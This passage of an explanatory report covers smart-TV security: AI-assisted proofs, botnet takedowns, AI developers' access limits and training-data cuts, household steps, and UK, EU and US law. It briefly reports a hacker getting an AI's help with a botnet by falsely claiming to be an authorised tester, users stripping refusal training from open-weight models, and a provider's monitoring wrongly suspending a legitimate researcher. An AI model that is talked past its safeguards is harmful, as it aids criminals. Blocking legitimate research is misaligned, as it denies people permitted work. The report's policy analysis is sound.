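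The formal verification proofs total about 180 million lines, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). A program of 18,000 machine instructions needed about 600,000 lines of proof, or about 33 per instruction. In the process, Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that ordinary fuzzing had missed.

This is strong evidence that proofs are becoming practical for small, self-contained pieces of software. Proofs for all the software on a television are much further off. The existing proofs cover only the parts of each library that the tests use, running one task at a time on a simplified model of a RISC-V processor. LG's televisions have ARM processors and run many programs at once. If a television's browser engine has 20 million instructions, a proof with 33 lines per instruction would need about 660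 million lines. The number of lines per instruction would probably be higher, because programs that interact are harder to reason about. The manufacturer would also need proofs for the kernel and for drivers from its chip supplier.

A program proven never to crash can also still let in the wrong person. A Google project comes closer to addressing that problem. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI agents proved security properties of the library behind the Signal messaging app, including that the two sides of a conversation are who they claim to be. The proofs apply to the unmodified code as 64-bit ARM processors run it. They are about 6.5 million lines long for this one library and rely on 26,000 lines of specifications and processor rules that people have to trust.

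Those trusted lines are the weak point. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that as proofs get easier to produce, the hard part becomes correctly stating what the software should do. For a television, someone would have to write down exactly what every remote, app and broadcaster is allowed to do. If that person forgot a case, the pairing check could still be wrong despite a flawless proof.

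Makers could start by using libraries proved free of certain kinds of flaw to open images and unpack compressed files. This would leave attackers fewer flaws to find, even if the rest of the television's software remained unproved. These libraries need no later patches for those kinds of flaw, so the protection would outlast the support period. Only new sets and those that still get updates could benefit.

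### Networks

Internet providers and home routers can protect televisions that no longer receive updates, because they don't need to change anything on the set. Researchers study malware to identify the servers that control it, then share lists of them. Encryption does not normally hide the addresses a device contacts, so a provider or router can check those addresses against the lists. A sudden flood of outgoing traffic is another sign of infection.

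An internet provider can block traffic to a control server for all its customers at once, which stops the attacker from controlling their devices through it. The provider can also warn the household, but it usually sees only the home's shared address and cannot tell the family which device to unplug. A router identifies each device separately and could cut off just the TV. Both methods can block something harmless by mistake, and both mean that a company monitors where a household's traffic goes.

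Takedowns target a botnet's control servers. ThaiCERT's *Kimwolf Botnet Emerges as a Major Threat* (2026) reports that the network company Lumen and its partners disrupted more than 550 servers belonging to Kimwolf and Aisuru between early October 2025 and mid-January 2026. Estimates from the end of that period still put Kimwolf at about two million devices. In February, the security team Unit 42 found a new version of Kimwolf that its developers had changed in response to takedowns in December. The number of servers disrupted therefore reflects the defenders' effort but is a poor measure of how many homes they helped.

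The FBI says that BadBox 2.0, a much larger successor to the BadBox botnet, was discovered after authorities disrupted the original in 2024. Cutting off one set of servers had not stopped criminals from infecting new boxes before sale.

The latest large takedown came in November 2026, when Google acted against XCPE, the botnet built on Videostrong's backdoored TV boxes. Krebs on Security's *Tech Firms Dismantle Botnet That Turned 1.3M TV Boxes Into Proxies* (2026) reports that the operation will probably also cut the botnet's access to more than 10 million other compromised devices, including karaoke machines. Google also banned Videostrong from building certified Android devices, which should make the lost boxes harder to replace.

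Owners could do little about XCPE themselves. IntelFusions' *Google takes down TV box maker's 1.3 million-device botnet* (2026) explains that if someone deleted the backdoor, it reinstalled itself at the next restart. The takedown did not remove the backdoor either. The number of boxes criminals control six months after the takedown would be a fairer measure of success than the number on the day.

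### AI developers

Companies that build AI models can make it harder for attackers to find flaws, write exploits and adapt them to other TVs. They can do little about the other two steps, because a home router works the same way whether a person or an AI wrote the exploit.

One method is to restrict who can use the strongest models. In April 2026 Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to security researchers, under a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic had reason to be careful, because in its tests Mythos Preview was far better than the earlier model Opus 4.6 at exploiting flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits when Anthropic repeated the experiment.

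Restricting access to the most capable AI models delays attackers, though by less than it used to. According to The Decoder, the UK's AI Security Institute estimated that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by four to seven months, down from six to ten at the start of 2025. A browser maker can fix many flaws in half a year, but an unsupported television will still have no patch when the delay ends.

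AI companies also monitor requests and can refuse them or suspend accounts, but they sometimes block legitimate researchers or help criminals. OpenAI suspended a researcher called log4j, who was studying tracking on a Samsung TV, while a Russian hacker got help with a botnet by claiming to be an authorised tester. Stricter monitoring would stop more criminals but also lock out more researchers.

This monitoring runs on the AI company's servers, so it does not cover a model that someone has downloaded and runs on their own computer. The company cannot see that user's requests, close an account or take the model back. The model may still be trained to refuse harmful requests, but users can remove such safeguards quickly, as Forkast points out in an article about Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. K3's files take up 1.4 terabytes, so running it requires expensive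 hardware, which will deter hobbyists more than organised gangs.

Leaving attack material out of training works differently, because every copy of the model has the same gap in its knowledge. Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to K3. According to InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), the company removed cybersecurity data from the model's training text and practice exercises. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that the released model solved 81% of the tasks in Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws, compared with 90.5% for a version trained with that data.

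K3 had solved only 33.3%, so the cuts reversed about a sixth of the improvement. Writing exploits depends largely on programming skill, which Moonshot wanted the model to keep. Moonshot said it aimed only to avoid releasing open weights that would raise the limit of hacking ability. By its own figures it succeeded, because an open model from its rival DeepSeek scored 85.7%. But an attacker who finds Kimi too weak can download DeepSeek's model instead. Removing attack material would make little difference to television security unless it were done more thoroughly and by most developers of strong open models.

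Moonshot also argues that open models let more organisations check their own software. Small TV brands and independent researchers could benefit from this.

### Households

The FBI's *Evading Residential Proxy Networks* (2026) advises people to install updates, use official app stores and avoid TV boxes that promise free films and sport. It also advises businesses to divide their networks into separate parts, and a router's guest network is a simple way to do this at home.

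| Step | What it costs | What it leaves exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Buy a certified device from a known maker | More than an unbranded box | Flaws found later, and malware that certification misses |
| Turn on automatic updates | Very little, though menus may change | Flaws the maker has not fixed, and all new flaws once support ends |
| Delete unneeded apps and use only the official store | Some apps | The remaining apps, and anything in the firmware |
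| Put the TV on a guest network | Phone control and casting may stop working | The TV itself, which can still relay traffic or join an attack |
| Disconnect an unsupported set from the internet | Built-in streaming, or the price of a separate stick | Attacks by broadcast, by remote control or in person |

Buying a certified device mainly protects against malware installed before the sale. Google Threat Intelligence Group recommends checking its list of official Android TV partners. Certification does not guarantee that a device is safe, though. IntelFusions reports that Videostrong exploited a gap in Google's certification tests, and that Google has since changed its review process. Certification is still worth looking for, because Google has not tested uncertified boxes at all.

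Software updates and app removal reduce the number of flaws and unwanted programs on a TV. Putting the TV on a guest network makes it harder to reach from other devices in the home, and makes it harder for an intruder on the TV to reach a laptop or camera. This works for a TV of any age, provided that the router keeps the guest network separate from the main one.

The best step for a television that gets no updates is to disconnect it from the network. This blocks attacks over the internet and the home network, and it cuts off an intruder who already controls the set. An American campaign, in a press release carried by Orange Leader, urges people to replace household devices older than three to five years. Replacing a television that still has a good picture is expensive, and plugging a supported streaming stick into the disconnected set gives most of the same security for much less money,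 until the stick's own support ends.

The FBI warns that malware installed at the factory can survive a factory reset, so the owner of an infected device may have to reinstall the operating system. Few people could do this on a cheap TV box, so throwing it away is usually more realistic. The FBI also suggests monitoring the home's internet traffic for anything suspicious, but the EFF, an American digital rights group, replies that the average person doesn't have the equipment and couldn't be expected to interpret the results. Internet providers and router makers are better placed to monitor traffic.

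### Whether AI favours attackers or defenders

Defenders may have an advantage over attackers because they can search their source code for flaws before the software goes on sale, and one fix protects every device that installs it. Proofs would add to this advantage, because even attackers using AI can't find a flaw that a sound proof has ruled out. *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This*, from Galois, a company that works on formal verification, argues that if AI makes proofs easy enough to produce, security may no longer depend on racing to patch the next flaw.

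Attackers may have the advantage because they need only one flaw they can still exploit, and they don't have to wait for a volunteer to review a patch or for a TV maker to test it. They can also use public patches to find the flaw.

The risk to old televisions depends mostly on how quickly fixes reach them. Suppose a fix for shared software becomes public, attackers need E days to turn it into an exploit, and a device receives the fix after T days. The device is then exposed for T − E days, or not at all if the fix arrives first. A laptop that updates within 7 days is safe if attackers need 30 days, but is exposed for 6 days if AI lets them do it in one. A television that gets the fix after a year is exposed for 335 days in the first case and 364 in the second, so its exposure was already long without AI.

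Televisions are safer when security fixes reach them sooner. AI can help adapt a fix to an old kernel and test it on emulated hardware, which would lower the cost of supporting old sets. But it cannot make the manufacturer release the fix, and it cannot update a set that is offline. Volunteers with a good AI model might write patches for sets that manufacturers have abandoned, but most televisions would refuse to install them because, to keep out attackers, they accept only firmware signed by the manufacturer.

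AI therefore probably favours defenders on new sets whose makers use it well, and attackers on sets that have lost support. Today's new sets will eventually lose support too. A television sold in 2026, supported for five years and used for eight, would go without updates for its last three years, from 2031 to 2034, while attackers could use the AI models of that time.

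## What the law requires of manufacturers

Manufacturers have mostly fixed old televisions only when they thought the fix was worth paying for, but lawmakers are starting to limit that choice. Since April 2024, British law has required manufacturers to publish how long they will supply security updates, but it lets them choose the length. EU law will normally require at least five years of support, but only for sets that enter the market from 11 December 2027. The United States has no general federal security standard for televisions, so its regulators mostly act after something has gone wrong.

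### United Kingdom

The British rules took effect on 29 April 2024 and cover consumer products that can connect to the internet or another network. The UK government's *Regulations* page lists exceptions such as laptops, medical devices and smart meters. Televisions and TV boxes are not on the list, so they must comply.

The *Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Regulations 2023* require any password on a new device to be unique to that device or chosen by its user. This outlaws the shared factory passwords that Mirai relied on. It would do less against Kimwolf, which needed no password, because the rule doesn't clearly require a device to have one.

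Manufacturers must also publish a contact for reporting security flaws and say when a person who reports one will get an acknowledgement and progress updates. The regulations set no deadline for fixing the flaw.

The third requirement is to publish the support period, which the regulations define as a minimum length of time with an end date. "Up to five years" would not be enough by itself, because it gives a maximum and no end date. A buyer without technical knowledge must be able to understand the information, and a maker that advertises the product on its own website must display the support period there as prominently as the main product details. The maker can later extend the period but not shorten it. The regulations set no minimum for how long the period must be, so a maker that promised only six months of updates would comply.

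Manufacturers must provide a statement of compliance for each product. A current label from Singapore's security labelling scheme, or from the basic level of Japan's, also counts as compliance, which spares Asian manufacturers some duplicated work.

Importers and shops have duties too. According to the government's explanatory notes, *Product Security And Telecommunications Infrastructure 2022*, neither may supply a product if they know or believe its maker has broken the security rules. If they learn of a failure later, they must contact the maker and notify the regulator. A company that sells someone else's television under its own name, such as a supermarket that puts its brand on an imported set, counts as a manufacturer and must follow the same rules.

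The regulations exempt products supplied in Northern Ireland if certain EU product laws cover them. A television with Wi-Fi would normally come under the EU's radio equipment rules there.

The Office for Product Safety and Standards (OPSS), the UK's product regulator, enforces these rules. According to its *Consumer connectable product security regulations* (2024), OPSS can order a business to comply, stop sales or recall products. It can also fine a business up to £10 million or 4% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, plus up to £20,000 a day if the breach continues past the payment deadline. The 4% limit is greater for companies with worldwide revenue above £250 million, including all the major television makers.

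### European Union

The EU is introducing its rules in three stages. The first began on 1 August 2025, when security requirements under the Radio Equipment Directive started to apply to internet-connected devices that contain a radio, such as a Wi-Fi chip. This covers nearly all new smart TVs. Makers must design these devices to avoid harming networks and to protect personal data. Devices that can transfer money also need protection against fraud. The technical standards that makers can follow include a secure way to install updates, but the directive sets no minimum period for issuing them.

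The second stage began on 11 September 2026 under the European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024), which covers hardware and software sold in the EU. Manufacturers must now report severe security incidents and any vulnerabilities in their products that attackers are exploiting. The *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026), from the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, lists the deadlines. Manufacturers must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the problem and a fuller notification within 72 hours. For an exploited vulnerability, they must also send a final report within 14 days of a fix or other remedy becoming available.

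The reporting duty also covers products sold before it began, however old they are, but it applies only when a maker knows that attackers are exploiting a flaw. Without evidence of real attacks, LG would not have had to report the flaws that Bitdefender found in 2023. The duty doesn't require the maker to fix an old product, and if no remedy becomes available, the 14-day period for filing the final report never starts. But makers must tell affected users about the exploited flaw and any steps they can take. That warning could at least give the owner of an old TV a reason to disconnect it.

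The main duties begin on 11 December 2027. Makers will have to:

- sell products without known exploitable vulnerabilities
- ship them with secure settings, and normally with automatic security updates switched on
- keep a list of the main software components in each product
- fix vulnerabilities without delay, and supply the security updates free of charge
- where technically feasible, supply security updates separately from new features

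The last duty addresses Franken and colleagues' finding that makers seemed to update a device's browser only as part of a major software upgrade. The list of components should also help a maker notice when a newly discovered flaw affects its televisions.

These duties apply during a support period that must reflect how long people are expected to use the product. According to Sorena's compliance guide *Support period*, it must normally last at least five years, and should be longer if people are likely to use the product for longer. It can be shorter than five years only if the expected use is also shorter. The maker must state at the time of purchase the month and year when support ends.

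Televisions often last longer than five years, so a maker that offered only five years of support might have to justify its choice. By the simple formula used earlier, if people use their sets for eight years, five years of support leaves 37.5% of the sets in use unsupported, and three years leaves 62.5%. The European Commission can set a longer minimum for a type of product if regulators find that makers' support periods are too short. How strictly regulators interpret "expected use" may therefore matter more for televisions than the five-year minimum.

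The main duties don't apply to a product that entered the market before December 2027, unless someone substantially modifies it afterwards. Each set enters the market when its maker or importer first supplies it, not when the model is launched or a household buys it. A shop could therefore sell leftover stock in 2028 that the main duties don't cover. Electrical Safety First's *PSTI* guide notes that the UK rules, by contrast, made no exception for products already on the shelves when they took effect.

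A company that breaks the Cyber Resilience Act's main security or reporting duties can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

### United States

The FTC relies on its general power to act against unfair or deceptive business practices, as it has no specific rules for connected devices. In 2013 it used this power against TRENDnet, which sold home security cameras, in its first case about an everyday internet-connected product.

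TRENDnet had advertised its cameras as secure, but a flaw let anyone who knew a camera's internet address watch its video without a password. In January 2012 a hacker publicised the flaw, and people posted links to live video from nearly 700 cameras, some of which showed babies asleep in their cots. Its settlement with the FTC barred TRENDnet from misrepresenting its security. The company also had to set up a security programme and have outsiders assess it every two years for 20 years. It paid no fine, because the FTC generally cannot seek one for a first offence of this kind.

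The case shows that promising security can be legally risky even when the law sets no technical standard. But the FTC's power has limits. In 2017 a federal judge dismissed its claim that D-Link, which makes routers and cameras, had acted unfairly, because the agency had not identified anyone harmed by the alleged flaws. The FTC would face the same problem in a case about an unpatched television that nobody is known to have hacked.

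In 2017, Vizio agreed to pay $2.2 million to settle claims by the FTC and New Jersey that it had tracked what people watched on 11 million televisions without their consent. The 2024 survey by FTC staff found that most products came with no stated support period. The staff warned that leaving this out might break the law on warranties, or mislead buyers if the maker had implied that the product would last longer.

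California and Oregon have had security laws for connected devices since January 2020. California requires "reasonable" security features suited to the device and the information it handles. For a device that people can log in to from outside the home network, a unique password or a forced change of password at first use can be enough. The law does not say how long manufacturers must support a device, and only public officials can enforce it. Its definition of a manufacturer also excludes companies that only buy finished devices and put their brand on them, which makes the law less effective against the unfamiliar brands that sell many TV boxes.

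In March 2024 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) created a voluntary national labelling programme to help buyers choose products. Its label, the Cyber Trust Mark, is a logo with a code that buyers can scan for details such as the support period. The safety company UL Solutions, which was meant to lead the programme, withdrew in December 2025 before any product carried the mark. The programme's weakness is that it is voluntary, so no maker had to meet the standard while it looked for a new leader.

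Federal action on TV boxes and proxy networks in 2026, such as the botnet and NetNut seizures, mostly targeted the people running them and did not require TV makers to fix anything.

### Two televisions compared

The table compares two hypothetical branded smart TVs made in Asia, each brought in by an importer and sold by an online shop. One household buys the first TV in 2022, and another buys the second in 2028, soon after it enters the market. The table assumes that today's laws do not change.

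| | Television sold in 2022 | Television sold in 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| UK: maker | No duties under the 2024 rules | Secure passwords, a contact for reporting flaws, and a published support period |
| UK: importer and shop | No duties under the 2024 rules | Supply a statement of compliance or accepted label; don't sell if they know of a failure |
| EU: maker | Report exploited flaws from September 2026 | Also meet the main security duties and fix flaws, normally for at least five years |
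| EU: importer | No duties under the Cyber Resilience Act | Check that the maker has completed its assessment and paperwork |
| EU: shop | Ensure the buyer gets necessary updates, under consumer sales law | The same, and check for the required marking and information |
| US: maker | No deceptive or unfair practices; reasonable security in some states | The same |
| US: importer and shop | No misleading claims of their own | The same |

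The EU shop's duty comes from an older consumer law, which has applied to sales since January 2022. The seller must ensure that the buyer gets the updates, including security updates, needed to keep the product working as the contract requires, for as long as the buyer can reasonably expect. The owner of the 2022 set may therefore have a claim, even though the Cyber Resilience Act doesn't require the maker to support that set. But the owner would have to argue over how long is reasonable, and the shop depends on the maker to write any patch. The shop may be able to recover its costs from the maker.

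By December 2026, the first television is more than four years old, and a maker that guaranteed three years of updates has kept its promise. If criminals start exploiting a flaw in the set, an EU customer should hear about it but may not get a fix.

If the second television is sold in the EU with five years of support, it gets fixes until 2033. A household that keeps it for eight years would use it without support from then until 2036. In the UK, support could end much sooner, as long as the maker had published the date. But British buyers may benefit from the EU minimum, because a maker has little reason to withhold a patch it has already prepared for the same model.

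The duties the table lists for shops apply to retailers that sell their own stock. An online marketplace that only hosts other sellers generally has lighter duties. If the seller is overseas and ignores the rules, regulators may have nobody they can easily fine, which matters most for cheap TV boxes.

### Enforcement and compliance so far

Britain's rules are the oldest of the new rules, but there is little sign of tough enforcement. According to its *Delivery Report 2025/26*, the regulator, OPSS, assessed over 100 connected products and checked more than 200 manufacturers' policies for handling reports of flaws. The products it names include thermostats, locks, plugs and children's technology, but not televisions. OPSS helped businesses correct the problems it found, and it describes the year's work as building evidence for future enforcement.

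OPSS also publishes its formal actions. The list for October 2025 to March 2026 contains five, none of them under the connected-product security rules. The closest was an order to stop selling a network cable that did not meet its advertised fire rating. The list is short partly because of OPSS's general approach. *OPSS delivery report 2025-2026* (2026), a summary by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, reports that OPSS resolved more than 14,000 cases across all its areas that year, mostly through advice and support.

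Compliance is improving, at least on the requirement that outsiders can check most easily, which is to publish a policy for receiving reports of flaws. *The State of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy Usage in Global Consumer IoT* (Panesar, Neve and colleagues, 2026) looked at 491 makers of connected products worldwide and found that 40.5% had such a policy, up from 35.6% a year earlier and 9.7% in 2018. Only 27.7% also gave timelines for responding, as the British rules require.

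Television makers did much better, with seven out of eight having a policy, though the sample is tiny and includes only companies that mainly make televisions. Popular products also did better than the market as a whole. At the British retailers Currys, John Lewis and Argos, all the makers of the 15 popular products that Panesar and colleagues sampled had a policy. On Amazon UK, nine out of 15 did. A policy suggests that a company is willing to receive reports, but doesn't show how quickly it fixes flaws.

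Compliance seems weaker on the support period. SafeShark, which sells compliance testing, checked 124 products over 24 hours and found that 92 did not meet the British requirements, according to Vigilance Security Magazine's *SafeShark exposes alarming non-compliance rates in connected consumer devices*. Only a quarter of the product websites gave the required support date. SafeShark's business gives it an interest in finding failures, but anyone can easily check whether a date is missing.

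The EU's reporting duty is less than three months old, so it is too soon to judge whether makers comply. *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (Markovic, 2026) confirms that the reporting system is running. Notifications go to national cybersecurity teams and ENISA rather than directly to the public, so outsiders will find it hard to tell whether a product is secure or its maker has failed to report.

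### Objections over cost and complexity

Manufacturers' most common complaint is that each region has its own rules. *Consumer IoT Device Cybersecurity Standards, Policies and Certification Schemes* (2025), from the Connectivity Standards Alliance, an industry group, describes a "fragmented picture" with no unified approach. A manufacturer may need separate documents for Britain, the EU and a label in Asia, even for the same television. Britain accepts the Japanese and Singaporean labels, which addresses part of this complaint without lowering the standard much.

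In 2023, before the Cyber Resilience Act passed, companies including Siemens, Ericsson and Bosch warned that there would be too few outside experts to assess products, and that the resulting delays could disrupt supplies as the pandemic had. This concern applies less to televisions, because the final law should normally let manufacturers assess these themselves.

The Cyber Resilience Act makes manufacturers responsible for the security of the components they use, including software written by others. A TV maker that uses an old, adapted Linux kernel will therefore have to port security fixes to it or get its chip supplier to do so. This work will cost money, but televisions stay unpatched without it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Two-Thirds of Open Source Community Unaware of Cyber Resilience Act* reports on a 2026 survey by the Open Source Security Foundation, in which only 32% of manufacturers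 listed the software components in all their products and 51% relied passively on open-source projects for security fixes.

The cost burdens small brands most, because much of it is the same however many sets a company sells. Suppose that testing and releasing fixes for one model costs €500,000 a year. Over five years, that comes to €2.50 per television if the maker sells a million, but €125 if it sells 20,000. Small brands may therefore use a system that another company maintains, such as Roku's or Google's, or leave the market.

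Some objections were milder than the public debate suggests. In the UK government's *Cyber security of consumer IoT*, a survey of manufacturers, industry representatives strongly agreed that baseline requirements were necessary. They found most of the British requirements fairly easy to meet, except for stating how long they would provide updates. This difficulty has more to do with planning and commitment than technology, since a manufacturer can't safely promise a date without knowing what its suppliers will support.

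Consumer groups argue that the rules should go further. BEUC, an umbrella group for European consumer organisations, called for updates throughout a product's expected life. The Commission's first draft of the Cyber Resilience Act would have required support for the expected lifetime or five years, whichever was shorter. The final law made five years the minimum instead of the maximum, which substantially helps buyers of long-lasting products such as televisions. In Britain, the consumer group Which? has pressed for mandatory minimum periods, because a published date helps only people who see it before they buy and have a better television to choose from.

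Supporters of a minimum support period answer concerns about cost by arguing that ending support early already harms other people. A household may have to replace a television that still works, and an unpatched television may be used to attack strangers. This is a good argument for a minimum period, but it doesn't show how long the period should be. Each extra year costs the maker about as much as the last but protects fewer televisions, since more of them have broken or gone offline.
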